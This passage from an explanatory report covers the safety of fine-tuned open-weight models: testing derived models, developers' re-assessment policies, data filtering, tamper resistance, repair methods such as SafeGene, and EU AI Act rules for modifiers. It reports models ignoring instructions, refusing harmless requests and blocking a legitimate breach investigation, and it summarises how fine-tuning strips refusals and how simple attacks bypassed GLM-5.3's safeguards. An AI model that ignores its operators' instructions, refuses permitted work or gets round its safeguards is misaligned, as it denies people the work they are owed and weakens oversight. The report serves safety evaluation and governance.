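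A modifier can instead test only what the change could affect. The clinic would check for invented facts, leaks of patient details and weaker refusals, but skip tests on biological weapons. This concentrates effort where problems are likely, and engineers often treat small repairs the same way. But the modifier has to predict the effects of the change, which can be hard, as emergent misalignment shows. A short automated test on unrelated subjects is therefore worth adding, even when the modifier expects no problems there.

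An auditor responsible for many models could test a sample. Suppose the auditor picks 59 of the 1,000 models at random and all of them pass. If 5% of the models were unsafe, the chance of picking 59 safe ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the models would fail. Testing the sample takes 130,000 answers instead of the 2.2 million needed to test all 1,000.

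However, nearly 50 of the 1,000 models could still be unsafe, and the sample does not show which, so someone who uses an untested model learns little about it. Han and Takahashi found that models with the same parent do not necessarily behave alike. Grouping models by training data would probably work better than grouping them by parent, since the data accounted for most of the difference in Cao and colleagues' tests. But modifiers rarely publish their data, and an auditor cannot sample private models such as the clinic's.

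The original developer can also test the most dangerous version that somebody else could make. Before releasing the weights, the developer fine-tunes the model to stop refusing and to become as good as possible at a dangerous task, then measures how well it does. If even this version gives no real help with making a weapon, ordinary derived models probably don't either. One expensive evaluation, done while the developer can still withhold the weights, can thus cover thousands of later models, including private ones.

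The result is only as reliable as the developer's attempt to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI regards any one-time measurement of those abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to bring them out. Modifiers may also use far more computation than the developer used in the test, especially if they train at Cursor's scale.

Worst-case tests also cover only what a model could be made to do, but most modifiers need to know how their model normally behaves. A worst-case test will not show how often the clinic's summaries leave out an allergy. The clinic would do best to test its model's everyday behaviour and refusals itself, and to rely on the developer for evidence about dangerous abilities if the developer has tested a modified version.

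### When the large developers test again

Developers also modify their own models, often several times a year, and must decide which updates need a full assessment. Three leading companies have published rules for this. The rules cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, but not most of the clinic's concerns.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit test. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model to outside users, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if it meets two conditions:

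1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. The company believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

To check the first condition, Google DeepMind examines the origin, size and general benchmark scores of various versions at the end of a post-training run. For the second, it may run shortened tests for dangerous capabilities. This approach tests only what the change could affect, and it depends on the company's own view of what counts as material. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes several of the latest changes but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

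OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists letting customers fine-tune a model, or releasing its weights, among the changes that can require a new assessment. Under the framework, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, its tests should include fine-tuning, which is the worst-case approach described above.

The default is more relaxed for models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, quantises or distils (trains another, usually smaller model to imitate). If the original did not reach the "High" capability threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. This default does not cover versions of OpenAI's most capable models, such as Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places above even the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

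OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework commits the company to updating the safety report for a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Between full assessments, it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model.

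In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move part of the assessment from release to training, when a model may already be acting inside the company's systems.

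Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. The company will also publish an extra analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping. A slightly updated model could therefore wait months to be covered in a risk report, although Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe the tests on individual models.

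All three companies look mainly for gains in capability, but fine-tuning often makes a model less safe without making it more capable. Under Google DeepMind's two conditions, a model that refuses fewer harmful requests would not need a new critical capability assessment unless it had also become more capable. Google DeepMind's other safety practices might detect the weaker refusals. OpenAI's lighter evaluations might too, since a suspected change in a model's risks is enough to prompt them.

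## What protects safety when a model is fine-tuned, and how well does it work?

The clinic can learn from testing that its model has become less safe, but somebody has to prevent or repair the damage. The original developer can act before release, because it decides what the model learns. A hosting service controls the training jobs it runs for customers, and the modifier chooses the new data and can adjust the finished weights. A modifier who weakened the model by accident will welcome a repair, but one who wants a harmful model will leave it out.

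### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Safety training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. A developer can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. The model then has little knowledge of the subject for fine-tuning to expose, so someone fine-tuning it would have to teach it the subject.

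In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower on tests of the removed subjects and about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

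The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models were substantially resistant, and their protection lasted more than ten times as long as protections added after pretraining.

Training on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly nine hours on one H100, or $17 at the price used earlier, so the cost of computation would not stop anyone from going further. Finding that much relevant text and judging whether it is correct is harder. Someone who only wants to bring out an ability the model already has can avoid that work.

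However, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The developer also has to choose filtering before pretraining, because adding it to a finished model would mean paying for pretraining again.

Filtering also seems to remove less when the dangerous skill is close to a useful one. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has learned much of what an attacker needs, which may explain why most of the ability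 remained.

The 81% figure applies to the model as Moonshot released it. The weights have been public since 4 November, so a modifier could retrain the model on security tasks. Moonshot's figure does not show how long the reduction would last.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make the finished model hard to fine-tune for harmful behavior. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that it has little effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported protections that survived hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

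These protections have done worse in later tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined published methods and found that safeguards could look far more durable than they were. Modest changes to the test sometimes made the safeguards fail.

A developer can prepare a model only for the kinds of fine-tuning it thinks of, while someone with the weights can make any number of private attempts and needs only one to succeed. Tamper resistance may slow a careless or impatient modifier, but a developer can't safely base a release decision on it.

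### Testing the worst version before release

If a developer cannot stop harmful fine-tuning, it can at least find out how dangerous the result would be. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web to look up what it did not know. For cybersecurity, they trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

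They then compared the fine-tuned versions with two groups of models:

- **Closed models.** The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields.
- **Other open-weight models.** Releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but would not substantially advance them.

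OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights. The comparison with o3 supports the absolute claim that even a deliberately harmful version stayed below a threshold the company had set in advance. The comparison with other open-weight models supports the relative claim that anyone who wanted such a model could already download something similar.

The relative claim is weaker because if every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last one, the small increases can add up to a large one, even though each developer's comparison looks harmless. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

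The study also covers only two fields and the training methods that OpenAI tried in 2025, and modifiers can now use newer ones.

### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, faced a harder release decision with GLM-5.3, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that it announced on 14 August 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built the model on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released in June. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

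The two models therefore differ because of training done after the shared base. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the earlier model. It rated the model's cyber capabilities as level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, and its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. The assessment covered GLM-5.2 as released, and only a worst-case test could have indicated how much more capable the same base would become with further training.

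Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and let only selected security partners use the model in the meantime. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

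The same article lists the protections Z.ai had added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after its release. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* lists software for running the model on one's own machines.

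The licence adds little protection. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released a 320-billion-parameter version under the MIT licence. That licence has no rule against misuse. It lets anyone modify and redistribute the work, and its main condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The article also contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

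### What the assessments of GLM-5.3 found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to trusted users because the model could build complete software attacks on its own. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

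GLM-5.3's safeguards lagged far behind its capabilities. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic can add filters and account checks around a hosted model, so this comparison shows what an attacker would face in practice, but not whether Claude's weights alone would resist any better.

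In another assessment, by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, since it sells access to closed models. So does Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) also quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming concentrated. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate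 a breach involving OpenAI's models because the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the warnings had been exaggerated. The weights had been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. By that account, even an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

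Three weeks later, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" was too vague a word for a period of expensive and hurried repairs. Lambert also noted that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit such a page.

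Lambert's evidence is relevant but limited. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, so GLM-5.3 may have been involved in harm that nobody has publicly attributed to it, and a month is a short time. Defenders also had time to prepare. Anthropic gave trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, nearly five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If the resulting repairs prevented attacks, the calm in September is weak evidence of what would have happened without them.

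Z.ai's delay gave its partners two weeks, which is enough to fix some flaws but short compared with the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones. By early October, Hugging Face was hosting modified versions of GLM-5.3 that lacked safeguards.

### What a hosting service can check

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a hosting service sees every training job it runs. It can screen the customer's data, add safety examples to the job, test the derived model, and filter and monitor its use afterwards.

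Screening catches openly harmful data but would miss the harmless-looking Dolly examples that did the most damage in the risk-score experiments. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed on OpenAI's fine-tuning service that attackers can also evade screening.

Testing the finished model works better in one respect, because it does not depend on spotting the cause of a problem in advance. At the 20 cents per model calculated earlier, a host could afford a basic automated test for every job. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. The host, unlike most outside testers, has that data and can write prompts that resemble it.

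A host can also suspend an account or withdraw a model later, unless the customer has downloaded the weights. The clinic gets none of this help because it runs its model on site, so it has to provide its own safeguards.

### Mixing safety examples into the training data

The simplest precaution is to include examples of good refusals in the fine-tuning data. Training on the clinic's notes adjusts the weights to produce better summaries, while the safety examples move them back towards refusing whenever the model starts to answer harmful requests.

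Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made a model substantially safer. With too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The starting model had no safety training, so the experiment shows how to add safety during fine-tuning and only indirectly how to preserve it. The *Self-Jailbreaking* study described earlier is closer to the clinic's situation, and there too a small amount of safety data was enough.

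For the clinic, 3% would be about 100 examples, some of which should look like patient notes. A doctor could write a few notes that contain a dangerous dose, each paired with a summary that points out the problem. Without such examples, the safety data might improve the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation but not how it handles notes, much as good conversations hid the effects of insecure code in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

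### Constraining the update with SafeLoRA

Someone who has trained an adapter can then remove the parts of it that seem likely to reduce safety. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, SafeLoRA, which works on the adapted layers one at a time.

1. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of a matching model with it. The difference shows which directions safety training moved the weights in.
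2. It projects the adapter's update onto those directions, which means that it keeps the part of the update that lies along them and drops the rest.
3. It compares the projected update with the original one. If they differ by more than a chosen threshold, it uses the projected version. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

If an update moves the weights 3 units along a safety direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the projection keeps the 3 and drops the 4. The dropped part may include something the model needs for its new task. A change along a safety direction is also not necessarily safe, so the method has to be judged by its test results.

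Hsu and colleagues reported that SafeLoRA kept a model about as safe as the original even after training on purely harmful data. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller benefit from SafeLoRA. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. They compared SafeLoRA with their own method and two other published ones, SafeMERGE and SaLoRA. SafeMERGE blends some layers of the fine-tuned model with safer ones, and SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module during fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the four tasks, in per cent.

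| Version | Harmful-response rate, 7 billion parameters | Task accuracy | Harmful-response rate, 1.5 billion parameters | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.4 | – | 43.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned, no protection | 47.5 | 90.8 | 54.8 | 87.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 40.6 | 90.6 | 52.2 | 87.9 |
| SafeMERGE | 37.8 | 90.8 | 42.0 | 87.2 |
| SaLoRA | 36.8 | 90.9 | 41.2 | 86.5 |
| SafeGene | 33.8 | 91.0 | 32.0 | 87.1 |

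SafeLoRA reversed a little over half of the safety loss in the larger model and less than a quarter in the smaller one. It made no difference to the larger model on one of the tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Task accuracy hardly changed.

SafeLoRA's inventors were not involved in producing these results, but Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method. They gave every method the same training data and safety examples but left the rival methods at their default settings. Tuning SafeLoRA's threshold to these models might have improved its results.

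### Repairing a model with SafeGene

SafeGene stores safety behaviour in an adapter that a modifier can attach to many derived models. Somebody has to build the adapter once for each family of models with the same architecture.

1. The builder takes a safe model and a copy of it with weakened safety, and adds a LoRA adapter to every layer of the copy.
2. Training teaches these adapters to make the copy respond to harmful requests as the safe model does, while it goes on answering harmless ones normally.
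3. The builder measures how strongly each layer responds to harmful and to harmless requests, and keeps the adapters in the layers with the largest difference. Keeping 70% of them worked best.
4. A modifier attaches the remaining adapters to a fine-tuned model and trains a single number, *α*, for each layer:

*W′ = W + α × B × A*

Here *W* is the fine-tuned weight matrix, and *B* and *A* make up the frozen safety adapter. Each *α* starts at 1, which applies the adapter at full strength. Training on a small set of safety examples can then lower *α*, for example to 0.8, in a layer where the full correction would be too strong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needs only about 20 *α* values, so the repair is quick to repeat whenever the modifier fine-tunes again.

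Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models with up to 9 billion parameters, using three collections of harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage of responses that were harmful.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.9 |
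| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |

Three of the models ended up safer than their original versions, and Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as safe as its original. Average task accuracy rose from 90.06% to 90.12%, but the gain came from a single run, in which GLM-4-9B's accuracy on news topics rose by almost six points. Without that run, average accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point.

The safety figures are less certain. All four tasks train a model to answer with a short label, the kind of answer that the automatic judge got wrong in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments. Some of the apparent loss of safety, and some of the recovery, could therefore be errors by the judge. When Wang and colleagues used another language model to judge 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, it classified 80 as harmful, or about 3%, compared with 43% in the table. SafeGene reduced the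 80 to 11. It therefore improved safety according to both judges, but their estimates of how unsafe the models were without it differ more than tenfold.

The tests also used only single text requests, without long conversations or tools. Wang and colleagues advise checking that a repaired model does not refuse too many harmless requests. The clinic's model, for example, could refuse to summarise a note about an overdose.

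### A patch that needs no training

The Safety Direction Adapter, which Han and Takahashi proposed in November 2026, takes even less work. Its builder runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original instruction-trained model, averages the intermediate results for each group, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. If the averages were (2, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the safety direction would be (1, 4). The builder then turns this direction into a rank-1 weight update, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter. Anyone can attach the adapter to fine-tuned versions of the same original model, or remove it.

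The approach fits Cao and colleagues' finding that models with weakened refusals still detect harmful requests. A patch may only need to strengthen that existing signal.

Han and Takahashi tested the patch on the public fine-tunes described earlier. They scored each model on four measures: general safety, refusal to assist cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability.

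| Group | Average safety loss before the patch | Effect on safety | Share of the overall loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.9 points | Gained 8.5 points, ending above the original | About 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | Ended above the original | About 36% |

The overall loss is the average across all four measures. In the Llama group, fine-tuning had lowered general ability by 9.5 points on average, and the patch had little effect on this or on how the models handled harmless requests. The patch can restore refusals, but not knowledge or reasoning lost during fine-tuning. The Llama averages again include the base model, which had not yet had instruction training.

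In the Qwen group, the main problem before the patch was that models refused too many harmless requests. The versions of the patch that most improved safety tended to make the other measures worse. Anyone modifying a model should therefore find out what is wrong with it before patching it, since a model that already refuses too much needs a change that reduces refusals.

A related method, SafetyLock, adds a safety direction while the model is running, without changing its weights. Han and Takahashi cite reported results in which it reduced harmful responses from about 60% to under 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data. They do not claim that their own patch would withstand an attacker who can see the weights and adapt to the patch.

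### Accidents and determined modifiers

The modifier's own methods are the most useful against an accidental loss of safety, and they cost little. The clinic would naturally start by adding safety examples to the training it has to do anyway. If the finished model still answers too many harmful requests, the clinic can try a repair, but this changes the weights again, so it also has to retest the summaries. An adapter that makes the model more cautious might also make it leave out details that a doctor needs.

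None of these methods stops someone who wants a harmful model, because that person can skip them. The table shows what each protection can do in the two situations.

| Protection | Against an accident | Against a determined modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | Does not preserve refusals or prevent errors | Makes missing knowledge harder to restore, but the user can supply it in the prompt |
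| Tamper-resistance training | May slow a loss of safety | Has often failed in later tests |
| Worst-case test | Says little about everyday behaviour | Lets the developer withhold the weights, but has no effect after release |
| Checks by a hosting service | Can catch many problems before use | Raises the effort needed, until the customer can download the weights |
| Safety examples, SafeLoRA, SafeGene and similar repairs | Usually recover some or all of the loss | No effect |

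The original developer of an open-weight model can therefore best limit deliberate misuse before publishing the weights. It can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, test the most harmful version that fine-tuning could produce, or decide not to release the model. After release, protection has to come mainly from outside the model, for instance from people who fix software flaws before an attacker uses a model to find them.

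## Who is responsible for a derived model under current rules?

The law is another safeguard outside the model, but it works only if it makes somebody responsible. For the clinic's model, that could be Meta, which trained the original, or the clinic, which changed it. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the clinic did far too little fine-tuning to be responsible for the model, but it is responsible, under different rules, for the summarising tool it builds with the model.

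### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the act does not specify when the modifier becomes that model's provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the derived model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. Because such a change is hard to judge, the Commission sets an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. By the earlier formula, a modification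 exceeds this threshold when starting from an existing model saves less than 75% of the total computation.

Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, over 300,000 times the compute for the clinic's job. To reach it, the clinic would have to train on 5 trillion tokens instead of 15 million and spend about $330,000 on processors instead of $1.

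A modifier may not know how much computation went into the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, a fixed threshold applies instead:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk. This is a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the act presumes that a model belongs in that class.
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. This is a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that can produce language as general-purpose.

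If Meta had kept its training data secret, the lower figure might apply to the clinic, but it would still be 46,000 times the computation the clinic's job needs. For very large models, the fixed threshold can be much stricter than the relative one. If a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the relative threshold is a third of that, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a modifier who cannot estimate the original computation has to use a threshold 50 times lower. More modifiers can therefore fall under the rule when the original developer keeps this information secret.

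Counting the modifier's own computation can be difficult. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, which may exclude the computation used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. For models with systemic risk, it also counts computation used to generate non-public synthetic data, including data the developer discards. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a modifier close to the threshold could reasonably place itself above or below it.

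The one-third test is not a firm legal boundary. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the test and the fraction as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the fraction more strictly, counting modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed one third. The difference matters for someone who removes a powerful model's safeguards with an hour of training, which might significantly change the model's systemic risk but falls far below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

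### Who counts as the modifier?

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to downstream actors, not to the original developer. If Meta trained its own model further, even using an extra 50% of the original computation, the result would legally be a later stage of the same model, and Meta would have to keep its documentation up to date. Another company that did the same training would probably become the provider of a new model.

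With hosted fine-tuning, it can be unclear who modified the model. The customer chooses the data, but the host runs the training and may keep the weights. The European Commission decides this case by case and regards control over the weights as an important factor. When a website only stores a model, the provider is whoever developed and uploaded it.

A company can become a model's provider even without changing any weights. Suppose an American developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU. If a software firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider.

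A company that uses a model only internally may still fall under the rules. The Commission regards such a model as placed on the market if its use is essential to providing a service to others or affects people's rights. Summarising patient notes could well qualify. The clinic is exempt from a model provider's duties because its modification is small, not because it uses the model internally.

### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

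For most general-purpose models, a modifier's duties cover only the modification, so it does not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model. The modifier must document what it changed and which new data it used, adopt a copyright policy for those data, and publish a summary of them. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its derived model under a free and open-source licence does not need the technical documentation or the representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

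If the original model has systemic risk, a modifier who exceeds the threshold becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk and takes on much heavier duties. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is a lot to expect of open-weight developers, since they cannot see what modifiers do.

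A modifier can also push a model into the systemic-risk class, because the compute used to train the original model counts towards the total. If a company adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which passes the threshold.

Few modifiers are near this position, but Cursor may be one of them. By its own account, about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 came after the base model, so the modification took roughly three times as much computation as the original training, or nine times the EU threshold. Cursor could argue that a programming model isn't general-purpose, since the Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. This would be hard to argue for a model that can follow instructions in ordinary language and work through long projects.

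### Duties for the model and duties for the tool

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use. A company that builds a system on somebody else's model may, like the clinic, be the provider of the system but not of the model.

| What the rules cover | Who answers for it | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | Documentation, information for those who build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, by 2 August 2027 |
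| The clinic's fine-tuned weights | Nobody separately, since the change is far below the threshold | None as a new model |
| The summarising tool | The clinic | The full high-risk rules if the tool is a medical device that needs outside assessment, from 2 August 2028 |

Meta has a later deadline because its model was on the market before the duties began in August 2025. It probably cannot use the open-source exemption, because the Llama licence requires extra permission above a certain number of users and the Commission does not accept licences with such a clause. The clinic should therefore eventually be able to get documentation from Meta, though that documentation will describe the original weights.

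Whether the tool is a medical device depends largely on its purpose. Software that shortens notes for filing may not qualify, while software that recommends a dose probably would. The clinic should write the purpose down carefully because, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidance from May 2026 treats a system as high-risk if its provider describes it broadly and does not exclude high-risk uses.

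Other laws apply whatever the AI Act requires. Williams and colleagues point out that EU data protection law covers personal data used for fine-tuning, so it applies to the clinic's patient notes from the first training run. The Commission's guidelines do not deal with liability, which is about who pays when a patient is harmed. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put this into national law. A company that modifies a model could therefore be liable for a defect without being a model provider under the AI Act.

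### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mayer Brown lists no change to the treatment of modifiers. The one-third test appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission can revise it more easily than the act itself. The Commission has said it may do so as technology and the market develop.

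Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, restrict the models' access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

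The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Both are original developers, so these inquiries offer little guidance on how strictly the Commission will apply the one-third test to modifiers.

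The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market. A recall could take effect within hours for a hosted model, but it would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Is computation a good thing to measure?

Williams and colleagues suggest that any rule for deciding which modifiers to regulate should track risk well, be easy to measure, be hard to evade and not cover too many people.

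Training computation is easy to measure, since a company can estimate it from its expected processor bill before training starts, without testing the model. The threshold exempts nearly everyone who has fine-tuned a model on Hugging Face. Setting it relative to the original model's computation is fair to people who work with small models. Training on the same text takes ten times as much computation for an 80-billion-parameter model as for an 8-billion-parameter one, so the same change could fall above or below a fixed threshold depending on the size of the model.

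The threshold deals less well with evasion. A company can stop training just below it, and several companies can also modify a model in turn without any of them crossing it. If three companies in a row each add 25%, the last model has had at least 75% more training than the first, yet none of the three has crossed the threshold. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up these contributions.

The most serious weakness of a compute threshold is that computation tracks some risks poorly. It is a reasonable guide to large gains in general ability, but removing safeguards takes very little computation. Cao and colleagues weakened refusals with short LoRA runs on harmless instructions. A threshold low enough to cover those runs would also cover the clinic and almost every other modifier, including the many whose models remain safe.

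### A threshold of 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower threshold, 15% of the original training computation, above which fine-tuning would count toward a reporting limit. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the limit and called any further training fine-tuning.

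They derived the figure from the smallest improvement that a test can reliably detect:

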